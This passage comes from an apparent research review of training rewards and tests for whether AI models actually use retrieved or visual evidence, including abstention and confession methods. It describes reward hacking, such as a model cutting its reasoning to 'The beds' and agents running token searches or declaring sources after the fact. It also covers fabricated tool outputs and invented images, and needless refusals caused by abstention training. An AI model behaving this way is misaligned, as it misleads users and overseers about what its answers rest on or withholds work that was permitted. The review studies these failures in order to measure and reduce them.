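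The labels are less specific to a single run than they seem, because they depend on the problem and the final answer, and Levy and colleagues kept only problems on which the model gave the same answer at least 70% of the time. A judge can therefore do well by learning which parts of a problem usually matter to this model. Their ablations with the main answering model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, are consistent with this. The correlation was 0.72 for the full forecaster, 0.71 without the reasoning and 0.57 with the problem alone. Removing the reasoning made almost no difference on this task, although they write that it hurts substantially. The forecaster seems to predict what the model generally depends on, which makes it useful for an audit but weaker for judging a single answer.

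The judge also needs training data from the area it will be used in. After training on two of three datasets, it had correlations between 0.37 and 0.65 on the third. Up to about 600 further training steps on that third dataset raised them to between 0.64 and 0.85.

In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) label each run of a search agent by whether its answer changes when the retrieved documents are removed. They let the agent finish its reasoning, delete the documents from its input, and have it write the final answer again. They then train a probe to predict the label from the agent's hidden state at the original answer. The probe scored 0.96–0.97 on simple factual questions and 0.87–0.91 on questions that combine several facts, where guessing would score 0.5.

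The agent may already have copied the fact into its reasoning by then, but when Cheng and colleagues also deleted the reasoning, the great majority of the labels stayed the same. Two other controls checked for leaks. The scores for the smaller of their two agents fell only slightly, to 0.93 and 0.84, on examples matched for length and number of searches. When they shuffled the labels, the probe performed at about chance.

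All three methods share the weakness that the Berlin example showed in removal tests. They label an answer as independent of the evidence if the model would have given the same answer without it. A judge trained on these labels learns to predict whether the evidence was necessary for the answer, which is the part of evidence use that deletion can measure.

The probe also becomes less reliable as the answering model changes. Cheng and colleagues included the probe's score in the agent's training reward. On the questions that combine several facts, the performance of a probe they left unchanged had fallen to about 0.6 by step 150. A probe they retrained every 25 steps, with new labels from 300 separate questions, still achieved 0.88–0.89.

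## Rewarding the answering model for using evidence

When a developer adds a measure of evidence use to the training reward, the answering model changes in whatever way raises the score. A measure that works well on a fixed model can therefore fail as a reward. Some developers reduce the reward for correct answers that the model gives without the evidence. Others increase it when the evidence makes the model's answer more likely.

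### Punishing a correct answer

*DeFacto* (Xu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model on three versions of each image. The first is the original. In the second, a program masks the regions needed to answer the question, and the model should answer "unknown". In the third, the program masks other regions and the model should still answer the question, so that it doesn't learn to say "unknown" whenever it detects a mask.

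The reward for the answer depends on the version, where each bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not:

- **Evidence visible:** [correct] − a × ["unknown"]
- **Evidence masked:** b × ["unknown"] − c × [any other answer] − d × [correct answer]

The weights are all positive, and d is larger than c. When the evidence is masked, the penalty is c for a wrong guess and c + d for a correct one. Two other terms reward the right format and, when the evidence is visible, boxes drawn around the right regions.

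Suppose the question is "What colour is the banana?", the photograph shows a yellow banana, and the mask covers it. This example uses invented weights of b = 1, c = 0.5 and d = 0.75. The model writes four answers, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

| Answer | Reward | Training weight | Training weight if d were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 1 | +1.63 | +1.73 |
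| Green | −0.5 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Yellow | −1.25 | −0.82 | −0.58 |
| Yellow | −1.25 | −0.82 | −0.58 |

The extra penalty makes training push harder against "yellow", the answer that the prior favours, but training no longer pushes against "green". The effect is worse if none of the four answers is "unknown". With one "green" and three "yellow", "green" gets a weight of +1.73 even though it is wrong, so training makes it more likely. Xu and colleagues first train the model on examples whose answer is "unknown", which should make groups without an "unknown" less common.

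The penalty is defensible because the model still earns full marks for "yellow" when the banana is visible, and "unknown" is the right answer when it isn't.

But a correct answer may also mean that the mask failed. Suppose the program leaves the evidence visible in 10% of its masked images, and the model reads visible evidence correctly 90% of the time. If the question asks for the words on a shirt, the model might guess correctly only 2% of the time. It would then answer correctly by reading the shirt in 9% of cases and by guessing in 1.8%. About five in six of its correct answers would come from reading the shirt, and it would receive the largest penalty for them. With the banana, which the model might guess 80% of the time, only about one in nine correct answers would come from visible evidence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their object detectors make occasional errors.

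The surroundings can also justify an answer, as when a price label next to the masked fruit describes it. For a person with a damaged photograph, "probably yellow, but I can't see it" would be more useful than "unknown" or "green". Penalising every unsupported answer equally would avoid favouring false ones.

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in this way and tested it on 1,500 questions for which people had marked the relevant image regions. Accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. When the researchers masked those regions, the model abstained 64.1% of the time, against 46.1% for the better of two comparison models. When they replaced the whole image, it abstained 61.4% of the time. The model still answered more than a third of the questions without the evidence, so the researchers overstate the result when they take it as confirmation that the model's correct answers depend on the image.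 They also didn't test the effect of the extra penalty separately. Their ablation, which lowered accuracy to 56.8%, removed all the rewards for masked images and also the reward for choosing regions.

### A smaller reward for answers without a search

Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VIDEOGYM*, use a milder penalty. Their agent answers questions about long videos. It starts with a few still frames and can search the transcript, a graph of people and objects, or stored images, or ask for new frames. Its reward is

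R = [correct] × (1 + 0.3e − 0.2 × [no search]) − 0.3k.

Here e is the share of searches whose results match the correct option, and k is a penalty between 0 and 1 that grows with the number of turns and errors. Before the penalty, a correct answer earns 0.8 without a search, 1 after a useless search and up to 1.3 after useful ones. A wrong answer earns nothing, so the agent never gains by answering incorrectly.

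The penalty treats a missing search as a sign that the agent ignored the video, but the initial frames may already contain the answer. Annotators checked 160 test questions and found the initial frames insufficient for 96. For the other 64, an agent could have answered from those frames without searching.

An agent that already knows the answer can also avoid the penalty by running one perfunctory search. If that search raises k by 0.1, it lowers the reward by 0.03 but avoids the 0.2 penalty. The agent can earn the evidence bonus as well by deciding on an answer first and then searching for agreement, because results will often mention a guess that was included in the query.

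On the same 160 questions, the annotators judged whether the agent had collected sufficient evidence. The agent had sufficient evidence for 108 of its 111 correct answers, compared with 95 of 99 for an agent trained with a fixed mix of questions. Both agents had the same reward, so the comparison tests the choice of training questions, not the penalty. It also measures whether the collected evidence supported the answers, not whether the agents used that evidence to reach them.

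### Comparing one region with others

*Evidence-RL* (2026) pays more for a correct answer that depends on the relevant part of the image. The training program takes the answer that the model wrote and calculates s, the drop in its log-probability when a region is missing. To remove a region, the program replaces the numbers that represent it inside the model with the average of neighbouring ones. It does this for a box around the object in question and for three other boxes of the same size. The margin m compares them:

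m = tanh[(s for the object − mean s for the other boxes) / standard deviation for the other boxes].

The reward is then

R = (score for correctness) × ½[1 + tanh(m / 0.2)] + 0.1m.

A correct answer with a margin of zero keeps half its score for correctness, and one with a margin of 0.5 keeps over 99%. A wrong answer with no correctness score can gain or lose at most 0.1 from the evidence.

In one training group, two responses correctly answered that there were four wheels. One assumed that a car has two at the front and two at the back. The other described the wheels that were visible: one at the front, two at the rear and a spare. The first response earned a reward of 0.11 and the second 0.78, whereas a reward for correctness alone would have been the same for both.

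Each answer needs four altered scoring passes, so a group of 32 answers needs 128. Scoring an existing answer takes less compute than writing a new one, and the model needs no extra passes after training.

Two controls support the measure. When the researchers put the evidence box around a random object, the average margin fell from 0.268 to 0.015. When they replaced the image with a blank one, the share of counting questions on which the relevant region mattered more than random ones fell from 63.4% to 40.4%. Even with the real image, though, the relevant region didn't matter more than random ones on over a third of these questions, either because the answer didn't depend much on the marked object or because the measure missed that it did.

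Dividing by the standard deviation creates another weakness. Suppose removing the three other boxes lowers the answer's log-probability by 0, 0.01 and 0.02, and removing the object lowers it by 0.03. The answer loses only 3% of its probability without the object, which suggests that it hardly depended on the object. Yet the margin is tanh(0.02 / 0.008), or about 0.98, so the answer earns almost full credit. An answer that loses most of its probability earns about the same, so requiring a minimum drop would help.

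### What a reward for correctness can teach

To find out what the evidence reward adds, the researchers also trained the open model Qwen3.5-9B on the same data for the same number of steps, but rewarded only correctness. The table shows accuracy on four of their nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | Correctness alone | With the evidence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 80.8% | 89.9% | 93.9% |
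| VLMsAreBlind | 46.4% | 72.9% | 73.1% |
| FREAK | 10.0% | 18.7% | 23.1% |
| MMMU | 66.2% | 36.0% | 75.7% |

FREAK is the most relevant test because many of its pictures, such as one of a pair of glasses with one arm, contradict what a model would expect. A model that answers from its prior gets these wrong. Rewarding correctness alone produced two thirds of the improvement on FREAK and nearly all of the improvement on VLMsAreBlind, a test of visual detail.

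This is consistent with outcome rewards, which favour looking at the image only on questions that the model's prior gets wrong. The 15,314 training questions ask about the number, properties and positions of objects in particular photographs, which a model often can't work out from general knowledge. Ye and colleagues' measure of visual necessity could identify such questions before training. A developer with enough of them may not need a special reward to teach a model to look.

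Across all nine benchmarks, training with the evidence reward produced scores averaging 12.6 points higher than training on correctness alone. That difference overstates how much the reward improved the model's use of images, because over a third of it comes from MMMU, where training on correctness alone cut the score by 30 points. That drop suggests that the run damaged the model's general abilities or its way of answering. On a stronger starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B, training with the evidence reward raised the average by only 1.3 points.

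### Credit for each search

Search agents take several steps, and a reward for the final answer doesn't show which steps used the search results. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, score each step after a search:

score = (1/n) × [log p(next step | results visible) − log p(next step | results masked)].

The next step consists of the agent's reasoning and its next query, n tokens in total. To mask the results, the program stops the step's tokens from attending to them but leaves the results in place, so the length and order of the text don't change. The program standardizes these scores and the outcome rewards separately within each group. Each step then gets credit for its own score, the scores of later steps and the final answer.

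The method needs one extra scoring pass. It added 9.2% to the time per training step for a model with 3 billion parameters and 4.6% for one with 7 billion.

Before the division by n, the average score equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agent's behaviour with and without the results. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, but not whether the difference is an improvement. An agent misled by an irrelevant page can therefore score as well as one that found the answer, as happened with the larger model.

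| Reward | Used supporting evidence | Used irrelevant evidence | Answer score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness alone | 21.9% | 11.3% | 37.2 |
| Evidence alone | 48.5% | 28.9% | 43.0 |
| Both | 60.7% | 9.1% | 50.4 |

With the evidence reward alone, the agent relied more on everything it retrieved. Adding the reward for correctness encouraged it to be selective. The F1 improvement is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the same model reached 42.9 with ordinary GRPO in another comparison.

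Guo and colleagues also tested whether the method needs to hide search results, or whether hiding any text would work as well. They kept the reward for correctness and changed only what the program hid. Their evidence selectivity score is higher when an agent depends more on supporting evidence than on other evidence. With the smaller model, the full method scored 66.7, while hiding a random stretch of text of the same length scored 2.1. Hiding only the unhelpful results scored −20.5, which means the agent learned to depend more on other evidence than on supporting evidence.

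These figures rely on judgments of the agent's written steps. In a related test, GPT-5.5 read whole runs and classified 41.9% of the agent's runs as driven by evidence, compared with 29.9% for an agent trained by IGPO, a method that rewards progress towards the correct answer. The judge could only read the runs, and its instructions were inconsistent: evidence that helps "verify" an answer counted as use, but evidence that "only confirms" a hypothesis counted as reliance on the prior.

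### Credit for finding useful evidence

Hu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-3D*, study questions about a room asked from a particular position in it. The agent chooses one of four tools, which return the names of likely objects, their coordinates, their directions from the viewer or a cropped picture. Before this training, the agent said a pillow was on a bed whether or not it could see the picture it had requested. This answer was right in one room but wrong in another, where the pillow was on a sofa.

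Their reward measures how much the tool's output helps the model predict the correct answer y*:

gain = average over the tokens of y* of [log p(token | output visible) − log p(token | output masked)].

This formula doesn't include the agent's own answer. If two runs request the same picture, they get the same gain, even if one answers correctly and the other ignores the picture and guesses wrong. The agent therefore learns to choose helpful evidence from this reward, and has to learn to use that evidence from the separate reward for correctness. Hu and colleagues also leave out the agent's reasoning, because it may already contain the answer, and masking the picture would then have little effect.

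The method takes two short scoring passes per run and has little influence on the total reward. Evidence one standard deviation above the group's average earns only 0.09 more than evidence one standard deviation below it, while one step on the five-point correctness scale is worth 0.2 to 0.3.

The benefit is correspondingly modest. Hu and colleagues also added training runs with tools that the agent rarely chose. With those runs, Qwen3-VL-4B scored 64.7 on their main benchmark without the evidence reward and 65.7 with it. On a stricter test that requires correct answers to every question about an object, the score rose from 23.7 to 25.7.

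The choice of comparison mattered more, and a bad choice gave worse results than having no evidence reward. Comparing the real output with random tokens instead of a fixed placeholder gave a main score of 62.2. Comparing it with the output of a different tool gave 21.2, far below the 58.1 from before reinforcement learning.

### Correct answers with invented evidence

A search agent can fill a gap in its results with an invented fact and still give the right answer. An outcome reward then reinforces the invention. In *SOAR*, Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to make the source of the agent's information visible. For each query, the program retrieves documents and separately prompts the model to write what it can from memory, without showing it the earlier reasoning. The agent receives both, answers, and declares which source it used. It is rewarded for a correct answer, for following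 the format, and for giving an answer that matches the declared source.

GPT-5.6-Sol then judged whether each agent's reasoning or answer depended on the information provided. It found evidence fabrication in 16.0% of cases for Search-R1, an agent trained mainly on correctness, and in about 4% for the new agent. The judge was instructed to ignore correctness, so these rates don't measure how many correct answers came with invented evidence. The new agent also receives its own recalled knowledge in its input. If the judge counted that as information provided, some answers from memory would have passed as grounded.

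The reward for matching doesn't show that the agent used the evidence either. By default, the program checks only for an exact match between the answer and the declared source. An agent can earn the reward by remembering the answer, finding a document that contains it and declaring that document, which is post-rationalization again. The method also adds work after training, because the agent has to recall its knowledge for every query.

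### Uneven credit and rewards that are always zero

A judge may recognize the use of one kind of evidence more readily than another. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026), on rewards for audio-visual models, reports a judge that gave credit for using visual evidence about three times as often as for using audio evidence. This may be partly because the models rely more on pictures. But if the judge is just better at recognizing visual descriptions, training on its scores would teach a model to describe what it sees even when the answer depends on a sound. A developer could check for this with questions that can be answered only from the soundtrack.

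A stricter test would avoid the judge by swapping the evidence and rewarding the model only if its answer changes to match. The same paper found that this reward would have been zero for every completion, which leaves GRPO nothing to learn from. Occasional successes may not be enough either, because if an answer passes the test 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success. A strict swap can therefore work very well for auditing a model even when it is useless as a reward. Measures based on probability have an advantage here because they can detect a small shift before the answer changes.

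### Raising the score without using the evidence better

Each design leaves the model some way to earn more without relying more on the evidence.

| Design | Possible shortcut | Closest test |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for answering with masked evidence, Xu and colleagues | Say "unknown" whenever an image looks damaged | Masks over irrelevant regions, and replaced images |
| Smaller reward without a search, Wang and colleagues | Run a token search for the answer already chosen | Human check that the evidence was sufficient |
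| Relevant region against others, *Evidence-RL* | Write only words that depend on the object | Length of the reasoning after training |
| Visible against masked results, Guo and colleagues | Copy text from the results | Use of irrelevant evidence |
| Gain for the correct answer, Hu and colleagues | Request helpful evidence, then guess | Edits to relevant and irrelevant evidence |
| Match with the declared source, Huang and colleagues | Declare a document that agrees with memory | Language model judging whether the answer is grounded |

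*Evidence-RL* reports a model taking such a shortcut. In one version, the researchers averaged the evidence score over all the words of the reasoning instead of scoring only the final answer. Words such as "so" and "that's" lowered the average because they don't depend on the image, and the model learned to leave them out. On counting questions, its reasoning shrank to an average of 3.6 tokens, compared with 49.3 for the version that scored only the answer. When asked how many beds an image showed, its entire reasoning was "The beds", followed by the answer 2. This version earned a higher training reward than the answer-only version but improved slightly less on the benchmarks.

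Copying works in the opposite direction, by adding text. Suppose an agent repeats a sentence from a search result, and each token has a probability of 0.9 with the result visible and 0.05 with it masked. Each token then scores log(0.9 / 0.05), or 2.9. A token of the agent's own reasoning, with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, scores 0.2. An agent could raise its average by filling its reasoning with quotations, whether or not they affect the answer. Such copying could explain the rise in irrelevant evidence under the evidence reward alone, but so could agents being honestly misled. A confident description of an image could earn credit in the same way, and a judge that reads the text would also score it highly.

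A model could also widen the gap by getting worse without the evidence. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 with the image and 0.6 without it, the difference in log-probability is 0.41. If the probability without the image falls to 0.1, the difference rises to 2.20, although the model reads the image no better. Guo and colleagues and Hu and colleagues hold both probabilities fixed when they update the model, so training doesn't directly push down the probability without the image. Hu and colleagues also compare runs on the same question, which cancels any drop that affects all of them equally. The probability could still fall indirectly. Measuring accuracy without the evidence before and after training would reveal such a drop, but none of the four papers that mask evidence reports this comparison.

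*Evidence-RL* comes closest, reporting an average accuracy drop of just 0.27 points across eight text-only benchmarks. But its trained model became reluctant to answer when given a blank image. Asked whether a cement truck weighs 20 tons, 20 pounds or 20 ounces, it replied that it couldn't tell from the image. The paper presents this as the intended behaviour, but the question can be answered without a photograph. A reward for using evidence should still let a model answer from knowledge when the question is about cement trucks in general.

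The most convincing check played no part in training. Hu and colleagues edited the tool's output so that the correct answer changed, and scored the agent against the new answer. The trained agent's accuracy was 56.8% on the original output and 55.9% on the edited output, while the accuracy of the agent before reinforcement learning fell from 49.7% to 43.4%. Editing irrelevant details had little effect on either agent. The trained agent evidently follows the tool's output better, but the test doesn't show that the evidence reward was responsible. Training on correctness and format alone produced 4.5 of the 7.6 points gained on the main benchmark, and Hu and colleagues didn't test that version on the edited output.

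## Getting models to say what an answer rests on

Even a model that uses evidence well will sometimes receive a blank scan or a lease with a page missing. Whether its answer misleads anyone then depends on what it tells the reader. A tenant who asks about the notice period could get any of three honest answers:

- "Clause 2 gives two months."
- "Most leases like this one give two months, but I didn't find the term in yours."
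- "I can't tell, because the page with that clause is missing."

Each is honest only if it matches what happened.

### Confidence and source

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, regardless of how it produced its answers. Suppose 60% of a group of patients have pneumonia, and a model reports "The film shows pneumonia, 60% confident" for every patient without using any of the films. Its confidence is calibrated, but its statement about the film is false. A doctor who already knows the 60% rate might treat the report as a second, independent reason to suspect pneumonia. The doctor would then multiply the odds of 1.5 by another 1.5, get 2.25, and put the probability at 69% instead of 60%.

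Conversely, a model can correctly report that its answer rests on clause 2 and still be badly calibrated, for example if it misreads the clause and answers "three months" with 95% confidence.

Calibration alone is also a poor guide to when a model should decline. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026) gives a correct answer one point, a wrong answer minus one, and an abstention zero, so a model should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If a diagnosis of pneumonia has a 60% chance of being right when the film is blank, it earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average, and a perfectly calibrated model would score higher by diagnosing than by declining. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* uses a criterion better suited to evidence, that the model should decline whenever its input doesn't support the question, however good its guess would be.

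An answer key is enough to measure a model's calibration, but not to check its statements about where an answer came from. Those statements are easiest to check when the tester has withheld the evidence, because any claim to have used it must be false.

### Requests with something missing

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes training for this situation. OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. For some tasks, OpenAI removed important content from the user's request, and for others it disabled a tool the model needed or made the tool return error codes. The table compares the resulting model with o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model.

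| Test | o3 | GPT-5, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers to chart questions without the images | 87% | 9% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable questions that the model declined | 44% | 53% |

The improvement is largest on the tests that most resemble the training. On AbstentionBench (the last row), which includes vague and ill-posed questions as well as unanswerable ones, the model still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. It may have learned to recognize missing attachments and broken tools more than questions it lacks the information to answer. The two models also differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole change. The deception rates don't include needless refusals either, so a model that always claimed the image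 was missing would score a perfect 0% on the chart test.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes two sets of 500 prompts that the company uses. In one set, the user asks the model to run code, read a file or query a database, but the model has no tool for it. In the other, the prompt refers to something that isn't there, such as an attachment, an earlier conversation or the contents of an unfilled template. When the tool was missing, earlier models often wrote out fake tool calls and results, while Mythos Preview usually said it lacked the tool and offered, for instance, a command the user could run.

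In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic gives the share of prompts on which each model avoided inventing anything.

| Model | Tool unavailable | Reference missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |

Mythos 5 invented the missing material for about 90 of the 500 prompts with missing references, three times as many as Mythos Preview. These rates probably overstate how often the models do this in ordinary use, because Anthropic built at least the tool set from prompts on which an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had hallucinated.

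Anthropic treats errors about the world as a problem of calibration, and errors about the model's own situation, such as failing to notice a missing attachment, as a problem of self-awareness. A model can improve on one and get worse on the other, as Mythos 5 did. It had the highest score yet on two of four tests of factual knowledge, measured as correct answers minus wrong ones, because it answered more questions correctly. Anthropic suggests that its readiness to answer also led it to invent missing material.

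Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 was less likely than previous models to hallucinate inputs in a broad audit of simulated conversations. The card's honesty section has no separate test of missing context, so it is unclear whether Mythos 5.1 has regained the 12 points that Mythos 5 lost.

### Why GPT-5 looks worse in *Mirage*

Several differences between the two tests may explain the apparent contradiction between OpenAI's 9% and the results of Asadi and colleagues, who found average mirage rates above 60% for every model they tested, including GPT-5.

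OpenAI took its questions from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts. Such questions tend to ask for a particular label or value, which may make a missing chart harder for the model to overlook. Asadi and colleagues covered 20 subjects, and some of their questions make sense without a picture. They added "Answer based on the image" to questions such as what phase the moon is in. OpenAI had also trained its model on requests with missing content, and its card gives a missing image as an example, so the test was close to the training.

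The models also ran under different settings. OpenAI's figure is for the version that reasons before it answers, while Asadi and colleagues also tested versions with reasoning turned off or reduced. Asadi's team sent each question as written, with no added instructions. OpenAI doesn't give its prompt, whose wording could have made the missing image easier or harder to notice.

The scoring could shift the rates in either direction. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or its actions. Read literally, this definition excludes a response that faithfully describes a chart the model imagined in its reasoning, which Asadi and colleagues would count as a mirage. They don't count an invented description if it includes a hedge, but OpenAI might call it deceptive. OpenAI's strictness can't be the main cause of the low figure, because o3's rate was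 87% under the same scoring.

A large part of the explanation is probably that OpenAI's test resembles its training. To find out, someone would have to give the same version of GPT-5 both sets of questions, using the same prompt and the same judge.

### Training on blank and unrelated images

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* offers an explanation of why ordinary training leads to mirages. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the correct answer. Training minimizes the average of −log p(A), where p(A) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer. The best possible model that uses the image has an average loss of H(A|Q,V), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. The best model that ignores the image gives each answer the probability with which it occurs for that question, and its loss is H(A|Q). The difference is

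I(A;V|Q) = H(A|Q) − H(A|Q,V),

the conditional mutual information between answer and image. It measures how much the image reveals about the answer beyond what the question reveals.

Suppose an X-ray always settles whether a patient has pneumonia. If 60% of the patients have it, ignoring the X-ray raises the average loss by 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If 95% have it, ignoring the X-ray raises the loss by only 0.20, so training rewards using the X-ray much less. The paper sometimes applies this limit on the added loss to any model that ignores the image, but it holds only for the best such model, since one that also guesses badly has a higher loss.

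A small drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that a trained model ignores the image. Across the ten kinds of images in the study, having the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, so the explanation fits some kinds much better than others.

Training data normally contain no blank or mismatched images, so the loss doesn't depend on how the model responds to them. The researchers assume that the model then answers as if it had received the most likely image for the question. That would explain why invented scans so often show disease, since people tend to collect and ask about scans that show an abnormality.

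Their remedy, support completion, uses each training question four times:

1. With the right image, where the target is the normal answer.
2. With a black image, where the target is to decline because the image is blank.
3. With a different image of the same kind, where the target is to decline because it doesn't show what the question asks about.
4. With an image of another kind, where the target is the same as in the third version.

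This changes the penalty for ignoring the image. For simplicity, suppose all three unsuitable images have the same target. A model that ignores the image can't distinguish the four versions, so its best strategy is to put three quarters of its probability on declining. Its loss is then 0.56 + ¼ × I(A;V|Q) higher than that of a model that uses the image. When 95% of patients have pneumonia, the penalty rises from 0.20 to 0.61.

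But a model can avoid losing the 0.56 just by checking that the image fits the question. If it then answers "pneumonia" from its prior, it loses only ¼ × 0.20, or 0.05. Support completion therefore teaches a model to notice missing or unsuitable evidence, but not necessarily to base its answer on suitable evidence.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different combinations of examples to test which ones matter. The table shows how often the model gave a mirage for each kind of unsuitable image, and how often it needlessly declined to answer when it had the right image.

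| Training examples | Blank | Same kind | Another kind | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Right and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Right images, plus unanswerable questions about them | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four versions | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training only on right images made mirages far more common. That fits the theory, but part of the increase may come from learning to answer briefly. Telling the untrained model to answer directly raised its overall mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%. The other rows show that the model learned to handle mainly the kinds of input it practised on. Learning to decline blank images didn't help it decline unrelated ones, and practice with unanswerable questions didn't teach it to check the image.

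The full method also has an earlier stage that trains the model to match each question with its image. On ten models, some trained more than once, the two stages together cut the mirage rate for unsuitable images from between 45% and 88% to between 3% and 18%. The matching stage can't explain much of the drop, since by itself it raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 45.0% to 72.6%.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which read a caption of the image the model had received. Its verdicts agreed with 420 human labels at a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.47 for a judge that saw only the response. GPT-5.5 flagged 96% of the responses that people considered mirages, but people agreed with only 60% of its mirage verdicts, so the true mirage rates are probably lower than reported, both before and after training.

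Wrong images are still hardest to detect when they are of the same kind as the right one, especially chest X-rays. This may be unavoidable for some questions. "Is there pneumonia?" makes sense for any chest X-ray, so a model can't tell from the film that it belongs to another patient. The researchers' audit found only two of 3,000 training pairs in which the wrong image could plausibly answer the question. That count looks low, given that two human annotators disagreed about 46 of 140 responses to images of the same kind.

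### The price in needless refusals

Needless refusals by Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% across four training runs, with individual runs ranging from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate of all, 2.9%, but declined 44.3% of the questions that came with the right image.

Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often images go missing. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests arrive with an unsuitable image. At Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rates, training would reduce mirages from four or five to about one and raise needless refusals from about 26 to 147. That is a poor tradeoff for an app that identifies plants, but it may be a good one in a hospital, where a clinician can resend a scan in a minute and a report on a scan that never arrived could lead to the wrong treatment.

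A developer can adjust the balance between mirages and needless refusals after training by making the model less likely to begin a refusal. In one run, this reduced needless refusals from 29.2% to 10.0%, with a mirage rate of 10.3%. Instructing the untrained model to abstain gave a lower mirage rate of 7.0%, but a needless refusal rate of 38.0%.

On this model, a separate program that blocks images that don't match the question led to the same mirage rate as training, 6.0%, and slightly fewer needless refusals, but it lowered accuracy more. With the right images, the untrained model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.4% for the trained model and 38.4% for the untrained model with the filter.

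### Asking the model to name its source

Declining is only one of the three honest answers. *GRACE*, the method by Zhao and colleagues that makes a model quote its evidence, also trains the model to state whether the retrieved passages are sufficient. If they are, the model should take the evidence path, quoting the key sentences and answering from them. If not, it should take the knowledge path, warning that the passages are insufficient and, if it likes, answering from what it knows. The reward is

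- 0 for an invalid format,
- 0.5 for a valid format but the wrong path,
- 1.5 for correctly taking the knowledge path, and
- 1.5 plus a score for the quotation and the answer for correctly taking the evidence path.

The correct path depends on what Zhao and colleagues put into the prompt. They included the supporting passages in half of the examples and removed them from the other half. The label therefore records whether the evidence was sufficient, not whether the model used it.

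The reward also gives the model no reason to distinguish between two of the honest answers, "I know this from elsewhere" and "I can't tell". Zhao and colleagues don't score answers on the knowledge path, because they want to discourage reliance on memory. A correct recollection, a false one and no answer at all therefore receive the same reward of 1.5.

When the model is unsure whether the passages are sufficient, the reward favours claiming that they are. Let s be the probability that the passages are sufficient, and c the average extra score for the quotation and answer when the passages are sufficient. The expected reward is 0.5 + s(1 + c) for the evidence path and 0.5 + (1 − s) for the knowledge path, so the evidence path's is higher when s is above 1/(2 + c). If c is 1, a model maximises its expected reward by claiming sufficient evidence even when it thinks there is only a 34% chance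 of having it. Giving the two paths equal maximum rewards would reduce this bias.

### Keeping knowledge and context apart

Pham and Tran have the model report answers from both the context and its memory. If a document gives a false date for a film, for example, the model can state both that date and the one it remembers. They first ask the model six times for notes from memory. Each note confirms, contradicts or adds to a fact in the context, or connects that fact to the answer. They repeat the request because facts the model has learned tend to appear in every run, while guesses appear in only some. A small trained network estimates how likely each note is to be true. The model then gives an answer from each source, and a selector chooses one or abstains.

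The notes come before the answer because a model that reads a context first tends to repeat it. The test used questions that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B could answer correctly by itself. When given a false context and permission to use its own knowledge, the model was right only 8.2% of the time without the notes and 67.0% with them. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the notes raised accuracy from 12.0% to 32.2%.

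The separation isn't complete, though. The notes respond to particular facts in the context, so the model apparently has the context as input when it writes them, and a false document could already influence what it reports as its own knowledge. Asking for an answer before supplying any documents would better separate the model's knowledge from the context, and Huang and colleagues' agent does something similar by using a separate prompt to recall its knowledge.

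The selector also needs the share of documents that are right where the model is used. If they are right 90% of the time, always following them earns 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8 points per question. If they are right 40% of the time, it earns −0.2. The size of the disagreement between the sources doesn't help the selector choose between them. When Llama-3.1-8B received a false context, the disagreement averaged 0.375 if its own answer was right and 0.367 if its own answer was wrong. When Pham and Tran gave the selector the true share of correct contexts, the method beat the best alternative at every mixture, by up to 26 points, but in practice a user would have to estimate that share.

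These scores measure only whether the final answer is right, not whether the part presented as the model's own knowledge came from memory. Pham and Tran's benchmark would allow a direct check, because it pairs each question with correct, incomplete, false and contradictory contexts. The part attributed to memory should be the same in all four cases.

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a more general kind of self-report. After answering, the model is prompted to list the instructions its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed them, and note any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores this confession for honesty alone. The score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalized for admitting to a shortcut.

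Barak, Wu and colleagues (*Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, 2026) explain why they expect confession training to work even if the model can fool the judge. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard programming task passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes them 50% of the time, so the model gets more reward by using the trick. It might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time by denying the trick, but if it admits the trick, it can easily prove it by pointing to the code. If the judge accepts admissions more than half the time, the model gets more reward on average by confessing than by denying.

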